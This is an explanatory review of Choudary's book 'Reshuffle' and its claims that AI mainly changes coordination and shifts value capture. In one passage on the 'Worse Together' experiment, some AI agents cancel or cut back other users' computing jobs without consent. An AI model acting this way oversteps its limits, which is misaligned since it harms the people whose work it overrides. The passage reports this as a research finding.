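# Sangeet Paul Choudary's "Reshuffle" (2025): its claims and its reception

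## What is "Reshuffle", and who wrote it?

*Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* is a business strategy book by Sangeet Paul Choudary, who advises large companies and has written earlier books about platform businesses such as Uber and Airbnb. He published it independently in July 2025. He argues that AI matters less for the tasks it takes over than for how it changes the way people, firms and whole industries fit their work together, and therefore who profits.

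The knowledge economy in the subtitle is the part of the economy whose output depends mainly on expertise, analysis and design. It includes law, consulting and software, as well as the research department of a mining company. Discussion of AI in the knowledge economy tends to focus on automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation, where AI helps a person do the task better. In a July 2026 interview, The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, Choudary traced both ideas to earlier machines. Those machines entered workflows that somebody had already written down, so it made sense to ask at each step whether the machine would replace the worker or help.

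A lot of knowledge work has no such list of steps. Choudary's example was market analysis, where the analyst makes up the workflow and changes it as information comes in. Such work is tacit, meaning the people who do it cannot fully explain how. Older machines could do little of it, but current AI models produce good market analyses. Customers can therefore do some of the work they used to buy from consultants, AI companies take over another share, and the consulting firm has to find something else to sell. Neither "automation" nor "augmentation" describes that last change very well.

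### From platforms to AI

Choudary made his name with *Platform Revolution* (2016), which he wrote with Marshall Van Alstyne and Geoffrey Parker. Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers and gave Choudary its strategy award in 2025, also lists *Platform Scale* (2015) and a post-pandemic version of it from 2021. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, puts sales of his books at more than half a million copies. He runs a firm called Platformation Labs, holds senior fellowships at the University of California, Berkeley and at Dartmouth, and writes a newsletter on Substack. According to Dartmouth's biography, *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, he has advised chief executives at more than 40 Fortune 500 companies. Nearly every biography gives this figure in nearly the same words, so it probably comes from Choudary himself. CXOTalk's *Sangeet Paul Choudary* lists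 clients including Nestlé, ExxonMobil and ING.

A platform business makes money by bringing together outsiders who want to deal with one another. A hotel chain runs rooms and rents them to guests, while Airbnb connects people who have rooms with people who need one. Van Alstyne, Parker and Choudary argued in *Pipelines, Platforms, and the New Rules of Strategy* (2016) that a traditional "pipeline" business succeeds by improving activities it mostly owns or controls. A platform's chief asset is its community of members, which lies outside the company, and its managers' work shifts from controlling resources to orchestrating them.

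Orchestrating here means coordination, or getting separate people, firms or machines to fit their actions together. In a November 2025 podcast episode, Talking about Platforms' *AI Restacking the Knowledge Economy with Sangeet Paul Choudary*, Choudary defined platforms as the most scalable mechanism for coordinating complementary activities and investments. Someone who thinks of Uber that way will wonder what AI could coordinate. Choudary's answer, in Getting Smart's *Sangeet Paul Choudary on Reshuffle*, was that every AI system builds some model of reality, uses it to make decisions and supports action on those decisions. A company could use such a model to coordinate its teams, which it now does with meetings and documents.

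Choudary also had a more practical reason for writing the book. He told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that after the platform books sold well, boards around the world called him in to ask what their platform strategy should be. He thought this was the wrong question, because the executives who asked it wanted to add a platform to their existing business when the conditions for competing had changed. He now hears the same question about AI.

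The "who wins" in the subtitle also comes from the platform years. In the same interview, Choudary argued that platforms enlarged many markets, but that the causes of this growth also led to the gains being divided unevenly. Economists and strategists use the term "value capture" for who ends up with the gains from a piece of work, as distinct from who produces them. It is probably the most important term in the book, since Choudary agrees with optimists that AI will make the economy larger, and most of his predictions are about who captures the gains.

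### Publication

Choudary (2025) announced on 16 March 2025 in his newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*, that readers could pre-order the book. He kept publishing essays on its themes through the spring, including one in April on the fallacies in the saying that AI won't take your job but someone using AI will. He also asked his readers for help. In The Digital Transformation People's *Navigating a Sea of Intelligence*, one of them recalls being invited to proofread.

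The paperback came out on 26 July 2025. Goodreads lists it at 460 pages, and Porchlight Books offers it as a print-on-demand title. Some references name Platform Thinking Labs, Choudary's own company, as the publisher. In India, Flipkart lists a hardcover from Notion Press.

### Systems of work and constraints

Much of the argument depends on two more terms. A system of work is the arrangement of tasks, roles, workflows and firms within which a single task has its value. Choudary (2025) notes in *The problem with agentic AI in 2025* that the phrase comes from the book. He gives the example of a bank that saves some money by using AI agents to speed up its reconciliations, the routine matching of one set of records against another. A competitor uses the same agents to redesign the whole process of taking on a customer, and cuts it from weeks to minutes. The first bank may have automated its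 task well and still lose, because the task had value only within a way of doing business that customers have now left.

The layers are nested. Tasks belong to workflows, organisations bring workflows together, and organisations compete in an ecosystem of suppliers, partners and rivals. In the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 591* (2025), Choudary advised firms to start with the outermost layer and ask how the basis of competition is shifting, and only then to work inward to the capabilities they need. Most companies start with a list of tasks instead.

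A constraint is the difficulty around which people have organised a system, and whoever resolves it can command a high price. Choudary's usual illustration is the typist. Correcting a page on a typewriter meant typing it again, so offices paid for somebody who could produce a clean page at the first attempt. Word processors made editing almost effortless. More people typed than ever, but offices no longer had a reason to employ typists. The skill premium, which is the extra pay that more skilled workers earn over less skilled ones, depended in this case on how hard mistakes were to correct, and it disappeared when correcting them became easy. The example suits Choudary's argument because it involves no intelligent machine. It shows only that a skill can lose its value in this way, and how many of today's professions resemble typing in this respect is an empirical question.

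### Unbundling and rebundling

Once a constraint has gone, the things it held together can be separated. Unbundling means breaking a job, product or firm into parts, and rebundling means combining the parts in a new way. Choudary's example, according to an unsigned online summary of the book titled *Reshuffle*, is recorded music. For decades, a listener who wanted one song often had to buy the album. Records and CDs had to be trucked to shops and stocked on shelves, and a disc with twelve songs cost little more to ship than a disc with one. Digital distribution removed that constraint, so songs no longer had to be sold as albums. Streaming services then combined the same songs into playlists and automatic recommendations. This gave the services a large say in which song a listener heard next, and power in the industry moved towards them.

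The story is a little too simple. Record companies sold singles long before anyone sold downloads, and the largest of them still own much of the music that streaming services have to license. So the rebundler gains power, but the owner of an essential part may keep much of theirs.

Rebundling can also fail. The blog review Manuscrypts' *Reshuffle* highlights the book's example of MrBeast, an online entertainer who had a huge audience but no restaurant expertise when he launched a burger chain. The chain combined ready-made parts for ordering, cooking and delivery, but nobody took responsibility for the whole, and it failed over quality control. In Choudary's terms, the constraint had shifted from obtaining the parts to making them work together.

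Expertise is the first part of knowledge work to separate from the rest. People used to acquire it through years of training and then charge for it, but now anybody can get some of it by typing a question. In the Getting Smart interview, Choudary described a passage of the book on education, where he sees three things breaking up at once: courses into modules, degrees into smaller credentials, and the nine-to-five job into many other forms of work. He suggested that AI could help recombine these parts around the individual learner, but he named no school or college that has done it.

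Choudary has since applied the idea to *Reshuffle*. In the book he had promised a companion guide for early 2026, which he began as a second book. On 31 May 2026, in *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI* (Choudary, 2026), he launched an interactive website instead. He explained that a book is good at persuading because it leads the reader through ideas in a single order. But an author's ideas form a web, so the author has to choose one order and the reader has to rebuild the web from it. Someone who has finished the book and wants to look something up, or apply it at work, needs the same ideas bundled differently.

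The site therefore offers a map of the concepts and the links between them, a scrolling narrative, and four pathways, on jobs, organisations, ecosystems and the wider economy. Choudary insists that this differs from cutting a book up into posts and podcasts, which changes only the format and leaves the bundle intact. That explanation is convenient for him, since he has a theory of unbundling to promote. But there is a real need for the site, partly because the printed book has no index, as Manuscrypts complains.

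### Three parts and four tensions

The book has three parts, which widen in scope from tasks and jobs to organisations and ecosystems. Manuscrypts gives the fullest account of the three parts.

"AI & the system" argues against seeing AI as a substitute for tasks. It opens with Singapore, which grew rich by betting on the shipping container, then covers cases such as Amazon's warehouses, law firms, Shein and Walmart. Choudary wants readers to see AI as a technology that breaks expertise into reusable pieces and aligns people with different interests. He uses the phrase "coordination without consensus" to describe AI aligning parties that have not first agreed on a shared standard.

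In "Work & Organizations" he turns to what individuals and managers should do about it. He advises individuals to look for new constraints and stop racing after new skills. For organisations, he discusses how to redesign roles, teams and workflows, using more everyday examples. The company Ramp, for instance, uses AI to turn customer-support conversations into podcasts, so that other departments can hear what customers are saying without more meetings and reports.

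"Competitive Advantage" has five chapters. Two compare tools with solutions. A tool makes its user faster, while the seller of a solution also takes on the risk that the job goes wrong. Manuscrypts found this something of a digression for companies that sell to other companies. The other three chapters cover how firms can use AI to reorganise whole ecosystems, what that would mean for labour markets and society, and what the winners do differently. Choudary's decision to cover labour markets and society in a part on corporate strategy suggests that he was writing for business readers.

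Four tensions run across this order. Two different descriptions of the book are in circulation. The one on Goodreads begins with know-how that passes from people to machines, and the one on Open Library's *Reshuffle* (2025) page begins with coordination and calls AI "a better glue". Both contain the same four pairs:

- **Workers and their tools.** Software that holds a worker's know-how weakens the worker's claim to be paid for it. It may also free a worker who uses it well from needing that particular employer.
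- **Tool providers and the firms that use the tools.** A firm buys AI to save money, and the vendor, who now sits in the middle of its workflows, may take more than the firm saves.
- **Consolidating businesses and the industries they disrupt.** Choudary's remarks to The OSVerse about customer support fit here. It used to be the business of contact centres, and Microsoft and Salesforce can now enter it with AI agents, without training a single human agent.
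- **Individuals and incumbents.** One person with rented expertise can attempt what used to take a company. The incumbents have defences of their own, and some are legal. An audit firm keeps its right to the final signature even if AI does most of the audit, and a copywriter has nothing of the kind.

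## Why does the book say AI's main effect is on coordination?

All four tensions follow from the claim that AI's main effect is on coordination. Choudary's main argument for it is an analogy with the shipping container, a steel box that rearranged world trade without having any intelligence. In CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, he said he uses the example because people are obsessed with whether AI is intelligent enough.

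### From steel boxes to global supply chains

Before the container, dock workers loaded and unloaded most general cargo piece by piece, in sacks, crates and barrels. With containers, a crane could do the work. Ports became more efficient, ships spent less time waiting and many dock workers lost their jobs. Someone looking only at the docks would have called the container a form of automation.

Choudary thinks the larger effects came later. Trucks, trains and ships adopted a standard container, so goods could travel from a factory to a distant warehouse without anyone unpacking them. A shipper could buy the whole journey under a single contract and count on the goods arriving. Manufacturers that had made their own parts or kept suppliers close by because transport was unreliable could now buy parts from specialists in other countries.

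The book's opening chapter, parts of which The Digital Transformation People published, then describes how specialised suppliers improved their components, better components led to new products, and companies separated knowledge-heavy work from manufacturing. Choudary calls this a cascade, with "one solved coordination problem, unlocking the next layer of opportunity". He contrasts it with compounding, in which a technology gets steadily faster or cheaper at what it already does.

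Places gained or lost according to how well they fitted into the new supply chains. Singapore became a transhipment hub. Jeff Towson, a consultant who devoted a podcast episode to the book, explains that ships bring containers there largely so that other ships can take them elsewhere. Liverpool, whose docks suited loose cargo, was among the old British ports that lost work. According to the blog post *Predicting the effects of AI on labor markets* (2026), Felixstowe, a private port that had no union at the time, took thousands of jobs from unionised, government-owned ports elsewhere in the UK. Choudary told CXOTalk that the book also links the decline of the Rust Belt, America's old industrial heartland, to falling coordination costs.

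Choudary distinguishes coordination costs from production and transaction costs. Cheaper production lets firms produce more and gain economies of scale, cheaper transactions move more business into markets, and cheaper coordination lets people find new ways to organise. He thinks AI's larger effect will be on coordination costs, although it is mostly discussed as a production technology.

Towson connects this with the economist Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. Coase argued that people bring work inside a firm when arranging it through the market costs too much. The shipping container mostly lowered the cost of arranging work between firms, which helps explain why manufacturers stopped making everything themselves. AI might also lower this cost inside firms, for example by replacing meetings and reports. By Coase's logic, firms would tend to shrink if costs fell faster outside them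 and grow if costs fell faster inside. A manager therefore cannot use the theory to predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

### How much of it was just cheaper loading?

The early history suggests that cheaper loading deserves more credit than Choudary gives it. According to the investment firm a16z, container shipping began in 1956, when Malcom McLean's ship *Ideal-X* sailed from Newark to Houston with 58 containers. Each was 35 feet long, which is not one of the lengths the industry later adopted as standard. McLean's company opened its service to Europe a decade later, and by the end of the 1960s it had 36 ships and more than 27,000 containers. For much of that time there was no worldwide standard, so savings in dock labour and ship time probably paid for a good part of the growth.

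McLean still wanted to do more than load ships faster. In *The Box*, a page of reading notes, Sundarram quotes Marc Levinson's history of the container. Levinson credits McLean with "a managerial insight" that a transport company's true business was moving freight, whether or not it owned ships or trains. Levinson thinks this helped McLean's containers succeed where many others had failed. So some of the coordination was there from the start, but within one company. Cheaper loading helped pay for the boxes, and the common standard then greatly increased what people could do with them.

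Containerization also took a long time. *Predicting the effects of AI on labor markets* dates the full benefits for shippers and consumers to the 1980s, and attributes 15 to 20 years of delay to government intervention. Choudary told CXOTalk that a change on the scale of generative AI typically leads to a "total reshuffle" within five to ten years. AI can spread faster than container ports because it doesn't require dredging harbours. But rules can slow AI too, and law, medicine and banking have many.

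### Automation, coordination and learning

According to Manuscrypts, Choudary sees AI working at three levels: automation, coordination and learning. In shipping, the crane automated the dockers' task, as AI has automated much of document translation. The standard container improved coordination by letting factories, railways and ports work as one system. AI might do the same for a company's departments, or for companies that keep their records in different ways.

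At the level of learning, AI changes how a system behaves, and the results then train the AI further. Choudary's description of Shein, the Chinese fashion company, illustrates this. Shein's software looks for trends online and turns them into designs, and manufacturing partners make 50 to 100 copies of each. Shein orders more of the designs that sell and drops the rest. The results for both groups help the software choose what to try next.

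Shipping containers have no equivalent to learning, because they don't improve with use. Towson describes the levels differently, as tasks, organisations and whole ecosystems, with global trade at the top. The container example fits all three of those levels. But if the top level is learning, shipping offers no evidence for it, and Choudary has to rely on companies like Shein.

### Coordination without consensus

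Choudary thinks the new thing about AI is that it allows coordination without consensus. *The 'bento box' guide to the Reshuffle of professional services* (2025) applies this idea to professional services. Lawyers, auditors and insurers have information scattered across incompatible formats and unstructured documents, and people piece it together. AI can read the documents as they are, so nobody has to agree on a format first.

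Earlier technologies needed people to agree on standards first. A container is of little use to a railway if it doesn't fit the wagons, and in the early years each company wanted its own design to become the standard. McLean's company eventually gave up its patents on the corner fittings so that everyone could use them. Railways had earlier needed a similar agreement about time. Choudary writes in his essay on agentic AI that American towns once set their clocks by the sun, so noon could differ by fifteen minutes from one town to the next. This hardly mattered to canal barges, but trains could not run safely over long distances until the industry imposed standard time zones.

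When people could not agree, a strong buyer could decide for them. According to the unsigned summary of the book, Choudary's example is the barcode, which spread because Walmart was powerful enough to insist on it. However, the American grocery trade had agreed on a barcode format in 1973, when Walmart was still a regional chain, so Walmart was enforcing a standard that others had negotiated.

Towson reports a travel example from the book. Online travel agencies are good at selling hotel rooms and flights, which fit into standard listings. A holiday also involves restaurants, taxis and day trips, which the traveller coordinates by switching between browser tabs. An AI agent can read all the tabs and put the trip together, even if the hotel and the restaurant have no agreement with each other. A reader who posted notes on the book in January 2026 wrote that value attracts participants first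 and consensus follows.

Choudary restated the thesis for *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. The magazine's one-line summary of *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (2026) describes the gain as a fall in the "translation" costs that keep teams, tools and data from working together. This claim is narrower than the book's and probably better, because a company can try to check it by counting the hours its staff spend retyping data from one system into another or explaining one department's reports to the next.

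The broader claim is much harder to check. A CXOTalk viewer asked Choudary whether any studies had compared the gains from speeding up existing tasks with the gains from doing new things. He replied that researchers can measure existing tasks but not a system that doesn't exist yet, so studies could offer only trends and signals. That is reasonable, but it means his claim that coordination will matter more than automation is a forecast based on historical analogies.

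### Does the comparison with containers hold?

The shipping container worked because it was standard. Choudary told CXOTalk that agreement on a common standard "totally unlocked logistics at a global scale". The container is therefore an odd model for AI, whose supposed advantage is that nobody has to agree beforehand. The history of shipping shows that reliable coordination can be very valuable, but it does not show whether AI can provide it.

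Generative AI is less reliable than container shipping. A standard container fits a standard crane every time, whereas Towson, who thinks Choudary is broadly on the right track, notes that generative AI can give ten different answers to the same question asked ten times. A manufacturer might close its own parts factory because shipping has become dependable, but it would be rash to close it just because an AI system usually reads the supplier's emails correctly.

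Some of the most detailed criticism of the idea comes from container shipping, though it isn't aimed at the book. Iker Echave is head of standards at DCSA, which writes digital standards for the industry. In *Standards in the age of AI*, Echave accepts that AI can increasingly make sense of emails, PDFs and mismatched data. But a prototype can look impressive when it handles a few shipments with a person standing by, while a real system handles thousands across carriers, banks and customs authorities. Every inconsistent timestamp or status code still needs interpreting, and somebody pays for a model to do it each time. The industry could avoid that repeated cost by agreeing once on what the field means.

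Echave also points out that an AI agent has to know whether a message is authoritative, as well as understand it. Experienced staff know which emails to trust and which field in a form is usually wrong. Echave works for a standards body, so he was unlikely to conclude that standards are obsolete. Cheaper models weaken his argument about cost, but not the one about authority.

The difference between AI and the container may also be smaller than Choudary suggests. McLean's 35-foot boxes were carrying cargo before the industry agreed on a standard, and Choudary expects roughly the same order of events with AI. Companies might first let AI translate between them, then agree on standards for the messages they exchange every day and keep AI for the unusual ones.

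### Five elements and one building

Manuscrypts lists the book's five elements of coordination as representation, decision, execution, composition and governance. Choudary apparently illustrates them with how the British controlled their provinces. Towson's example of a large construction project is easier to follow. The architect, builders, plumbers, electricians and interior designers all have their own drawings and records, and some of what they know is only in their heads. People now have to fit all of this together.

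Suppose plumbers want to run a drainpipe through the same stretch of ceiling where electricians want to put their cables. Representation means building a shared picture of the situation. An AI system would read both sets of drawings, the emails and a transcript of the last site meeting, and detect the clash. The decision is whether to move the pipe, move the cables or lower the ceiling, given what each would cost. In execution, the system sends each trade a corrected drawing in the format that trade uses, and changes the orders for materials. Composition means fitting the separate jobs together into a building, so that nobody closes the ceiling before the plumbers have finished. Governance includes checking that the trades did what they were supposed to, recording who approved the change and learning from the result.

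AI is already useful for representation. According to Construction Briefs' *After the Platform*, a building professional can give it a digital model, a specification book, a video of the site and an email thread, and get back whatever the user needs, such as a list of jobs or an audio summary for the drive home.

But architects have long had software for making a shared picture. Building information modelling lets them design in three dimensions and include far more information than a paper drawing can hold. In *Architects, Builders, and the Failed Promise of Deep Collaboration*, Garmisa, Bernstein and colleagues write that this software has saturated the market, yet the documents architects give their clients have not changed substantially since the mid-1970s. They expect the traditional set of two-dimensional documents to remain the industry standard for the foreseeable future, even with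 AI.

One likely reason is that a construction drawing is usually part of a contract, and a firm that issues a faulty one may have to pay for the consequences. The plumbers and the electricians may both understand that their plans clash and still disagree about who should pay to change them. A better representation won't settle this, because somebody needs the authority to decide and the firms have different owners.

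### When the parties want different things

Manuscrypts describes AI's "superpower" in the book as coordination among actors with "divergent incentives". Translation can remove misunderstandings between such actors, but some of their disagreements, like the construction dispute, come from those incentives.

A recent experiment, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), separates the two problems quite well, although it does not discuss *Reshuffle*. Several users needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either a single AI agent acted for all of them, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. Incompatible formats were not a problem, and the users' requests left room for sensible compromises, but the separate agents still did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

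In the computing test, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs of varying importance, and the budget could not cover them all. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. As teams grew, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents also often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent.

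The clinic test shows most clearly that missing information was only part of the problem. The clinic was fully booked, so an agent could get an urgent patient seen only by moving someone else's routine appointment. In some scenarios, the relevant facts arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients in those scenarios whom the Opus 5 teams failed to give a timely appointment, an agent had every fact about the urgency by the end. Missing information explained more of the failures with Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model.

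Some of these results favour Choudary. A single AI coordinator did better than a group of separate agents, and he could fairly say he has been recommending that approach. A shared representation also helped. In the clinic, with four of the five models, teams that had only the shared patient notes and calendar did at least as well as teams that could also send messages.

The remedies fit Choudary's argument less well. In another test, four users each wanted a software change approved before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all of them. The teams reached 97% of the best possible result when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a team leader dropped the last request at the outset. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, provided they knew the order. It helped a great deal that somebody had already decided whose request mattered most. A manager can decide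 this inside a company, but two companies in a dispute have no manager in common.

AI may be able to help with disagreements more directly. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes possible tools that would find complicated bargains quickly, or act as a trusted go-between for information too sensitive to share openly. These tools could be very useful, but they would help people reach agreement, so they would not be examples of coordination without consensus.

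Choudary's answer seems to be that people will join a system because it is useful and stay because they have come to depend on it. Manuscrypts quotes the book as saying that control "is earned by solving coordination problems", and that dominance does not guarantee control, "but dependence does". This is plausible enough. Plenty of merchants dislike the fees on a large online marketplace but still sell there because leaving would cost them more. The marketplace has become important enough to set the fees even though its conflict of interest with the merchants is unresolved.

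## Which workers and firms does the book expect to win?

A marketplace can set its fees because merchants struggle to find customers without it. Choudary generalizes that when a technology removes one constraint, value moves to whoever resolves the one that remains. Manuscrypts quotes the book's version of this rule for workers: "Don't follow the skill, follow the constraint".

The plastics industry is an example of how this might work for a firm. Chemists used to find new compounds by running many laboratory tests. AI can now propose many compounds, and customers have more uses for them. Choudary told The OSVerse that value therefore shifts to matching the right compound to the right manufacturing process and customer.

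### Scarcity, risk and coordination

The book describes three kinds of constraint, and Manuscrypts lists an occupation for each. Scarcity means that few people can do something others need. Ships used to carry a radio operator because hardly anyone else on board could send and read Morse code, until modern equipment made the job unnecessary. Risk means that somebody has to answer for what goes wrong. Choudary told CXOTalk that machines perform all of the anaesthesiologist's tasks in the operating theatre, but that the anaesthesiologist still earns a high salary for making sure the patient gets the right dose at the right moment. Coordination means getting different people to work towards the same result. A film producer may not write, act or operate a camera, but gets those who do, and the financiers, to make the same film.

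AI makes expertise less scarce, so Choudary expects value to move towards risk and coordination. In the unsigned summary's example, a law firm adopts AI drafting tools and its lawyers produce more, but its margins may shrink, presumably because rival firms can buy the same tools and clients know that drafting now costs less.

The three constraints are harder to separate than this suggests. Anaesthesiologists are responsible for risk, but they also still put in breathing tubes by hand and need a licence and many years of training. This makes them scarce, so we can't tell from their salaries how much the risk alone is worth. A film producer anybody could replace would earn little, however much coordinating the job involved. In the 2026 interview, Choudary advised chief executives to "follow the scarcity". Taking on risk or coordination therefore helps only if few other people can do the same.

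The new scarcity may not last either. Choudary's *Scarcity and strategy* describes how studios bid extraordinary sums for creative talent and well-known stories after video streaming removed the old limits on distribution. He says scarcity moved to talent and stories "temporarily".

### Three kinds of value

Choudary also distinguishes three kinds of value that work or knowledge can have. Intrinsic value is subjective and comes from what it means to people. Economic value is what somebody will pay for it. Contextual value is what it contributes within a particular system of work.

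One of the book's examples is the taxi driver who knows every street in the city. That knowledge is as impressive as before, but satellite navigation has lowered its economic value, because passengers won't pay extra for it when a newcomer with a phone can find the same address. Its contextual value has fallen too, because a taxi firm no longer depends on it to get cars to customers.

Choudary's *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI* applies the same reasoning to degrees and professional certificates. Employers treated them as evidence of competence while knowledge was expensive to acquire. Now that knowledge is more abundant, its price falls even though its intrinsic value is the same.

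Workers whose skill loses its value can sometimes charge for something else. Choudary told CXOTalk about the book's example of magicians, who lost out when the internet let anyone explain a new trick to everyone. He said magicians now rarely invent tricks and instead put old ones into new stories and bigger spectacles, because audiences had always been paying for a sense of wonder. This is good advice for magicians, but it is harder to apply to most office workers, who have no audience.

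### "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will"

Most career advice about AI still concerns skills, and this saying is its best-known form. Choudary's *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* (2025), an essay based on ideas from the book, calls it "true, but utterly useless". He compares it to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that held in 1940 while the German army went round them. He finds eight fallacies in it:

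| Fallacy | What people assume | Choudary's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Automation or augmentation | AI will either do my task or help me do it. | The task itself may stop mattering. |
| Productivity gains | If I get more done, I'll be worth more. | Whoever coordinates the work may keep the gain. |
| Static jobs | My job stays the same, with better tools. | Employers created the job to solve a problem, and the problem may go away. |
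| Me against someone using AI | I'm racing my colleagues to master AI. | The thing we are racing to perfect may lose its value. |
| Workflow continuity | AI will make our process faster. | A new process may leave out my step. |
| Neutral tools | AI is only a tool. | Tools change who makes decisions, as Excel did in the 1990s. |
| Stable salary | I still have a job, so I'm fine. | Pay can fall while the job remains. |
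| Stable firm | We can add AI to our strategy. | AI changes how the firm makes decisions and organises itself. |

By Choudary's account, typists expected to compete with other typists who had or hadn't learned to use a word processor. The word processor did make them better at typing, but their skill lost its premium once mistakes were easy to correct. Because managers could now correct their own letters, a good typist could lose work to a boss who typed badly.

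Choudary somewhat underrates what typists could gain by learning word processing. Typing jobs declined over decades, and a typist who learned it early may have gained many more years of work. The saying may be useless for planning a career but still be sensible advice for someone who needs to keep a job until next year.

Choudary's example of falling pay is the session musician, who plays on other people's recordings. Musicians record far more music than they did before streaming, so there is more session work. But each play of a recording brings in less money, and a few headline artists take much of it. Session musicians still have their jobs, but the work no longer pays enough to justify the effort.

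AI could produce the same result by making weaker workers as good as stronger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert analyst writes 20 reports a month and earns £4,000, while a novice writes 10 and earns £2,000. Each report costs the firm £200 in wages. AI then enables the novice to write 20 equally good reports a month but does nothing for the expert. The novice's reports now cost £100 each, while the expert's still cost £200. If the firm can find plenty of novices, it has no reason to pay an expert more than £2,000, so the expert loses the £2,000 skill premium despite working as well as before.

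This depends on the assumptions. If AI also doubled the expert's output, to 40 reports, the expert would still be worth twice as much as the novice. And if firms had to compete for novices, everyone's pay might settle at £3,000, which would remove the premium by raising novices' pay.

### Has pay actually fallen?

According to the blog post *Worried AI is going to take your job?*, the book cites a Harvard Business School study in which AI narrowed the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers from over 20% to 4%. This supports the claim that novices catch up, but the book's argument also depends on the pay gap shrinking, which a smaller performance gap doesn't establish.

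Novices may not always catch up, either. In Thriving on Overload's *Sangeet Paul Choudary and Ross Dawson debate AI* (2024), which came out before the book, the host, Dawson, cited a forecasting study that found no difference in AI's effect on strong and weak performers. He thought a skilled strategist might gain more than an unskilled one, who wouldn't know where to apply the answers. Choudary agreed that it depends on the skill. He also called his account of how workers lose bargaining power inside firms "still hypotheses".

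Earnings records so far give little support to the pay claim. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and matched their answers to official records. The workers saved about 3% of their time on average. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

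Choudary answers statistics that show little change by arguing that most economic indicators measure continuity and miss the loss of value within a job. This argument works for job counts but less well for earnings, since records would show a general pay cut even if everyone kept the same job title. He could more fairly object that the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and that an average can hide losses for experts and gains for novices.

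Young workers in the United States seem to have lost jobs more than pay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall, and pay changed much less than employment. This fits poorly with the levelling argument, because if AI turned novices into experts, employers should want more novices, and these employers apparently wanted fewer.

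Choudary's explanation in 2026 was closer to these findings than to the levelling argument. He told The OSVerse that a firm may find an untrained person more trouble to work with than a well-trained AI, and so not hire the person. Young people then lose the early jobs in which people used to develop judgement. In that case, the experts in the invented example would keep their premium, at least until they retired.

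### Above and below the algorithm

Choudary expects pay to depend more and more on whether someone works above or below the algorithm. People above it design or steer the software that allocates work, while the software directs the interchangeable workers below it. At Uber, the data scientists who build the allocation system earn good salaries and company shares, while the system assigns rides and sets drivers' pay.

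Choudary thinks drivers' pay fell partly because navigation apps let more people drive and partly because an algorithm now set the pay. Once the app had taken over the part of the job that distinguished one driver from another, Uber could send any of them. In the CXOTalk interview, he said AI would have the same effect on knowledge work as it takes over whatever one professional does better than another.

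A reader who worked in online advertising told Choudary that skilled workers there had already trained the advertising algorithms by working alongside them for years. The knowledge of how to allocate the work passed into the software, leaving people with tasks that needed less skill. The workers had used the technology well, as the saying about AI recommends, and doing so had weakened their position.

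*Worried AI is going to take your job?* lists managing risk and coordination among the ways to stay above the algorithm. This is more encouraging than having to become a data scientist, but not everyone can work above the algorithm. Uber has millions of drivers and needs far fewer people to design the system that directs them.

### Why Shein gains more than its factories

The same division applies to firms. Clothing factories have become much more productive over the past two decades, but *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* argues that most of the gain has gone to companies like Shein, rather than to the factories or their workers, because these companies decide what gets made, when and in what quantity. If one factory buys a faster machine, others can buy it too, and Shein can give its orders to whichever offers the best terms.

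Choudary connects this with Ricardian rent. David Ricardo explained in the early nineteenth century why the owners of the best farmland could gain when farming became more profitable: farmers competed to rent it, and nobody could make more of it. For Choudary, the scarce asset is now often control over coordination. Shein learns which designs sell and which factories suit which designs and markets. A factory can't easily learn the same things because it sees only its own orders.

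But AI explains only part of this. Large retailers played small clothing suppliers off against one another long before Shein existed. A factory could still bargain if it made a fabric nobody else could make.

Choudary favours companies that rebuild their business around a new technology over those that add it to what they already do. Getting Smart discussed the book's comparison of two design-software companies, Adobe and Figma. Adobe moved to the cloud but kept the design file at the centre of its products. Figma stored each element of a design centrally, so that several people could work on the same version at once. The advantage may not last, though. By 2026 Choudary was telling The OSVerse that Figma had the same problem with AI that Adobe had had with the cloud.

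### Selling a tool or taking the risk

Manuscrypts quotes the book's claim that "tools amplify performance but solutions absorb risk". A program that helps people fill in their tax returns is a tool, while a firm that files the return and pays the penalty for any errors sells a solution and can charge more for it.

How much more depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of returns contain an error that costs £10,000. The firm then has to put aside £100 for each return, and a fee of £150 leaves £50 for everything else. If AI cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the firm needs to put aside only £10 and has £140 left. It keeps this gain only while customers can't find another firm willing to take the same risk for less. If it has underestimated the error rate, the losses could ruin it.

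The book also compares two companies in car insurance claims. One is Tractable, a British company. Fortune (2021) reported that its software gives drivers an instant repair estimate from photographs of the damage. Manuscrypts calls the other "CC", which is almost certainly CCC Intelligent Solutions, an American company. CCC reports in *Claims That Just Work* that its network includes more than 300 insurers and 5,000 parts suppliers.

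Manuscrypts says the comparison illustrates "control without consensus", which is similar to coordination without consensus. Tractable's software can assess a dented door even if the insurer and the garage keep their records differently. But a claim also needs a garage to do the work, a supplier to send the part and an insurer to pay, and many of them already use CCC.

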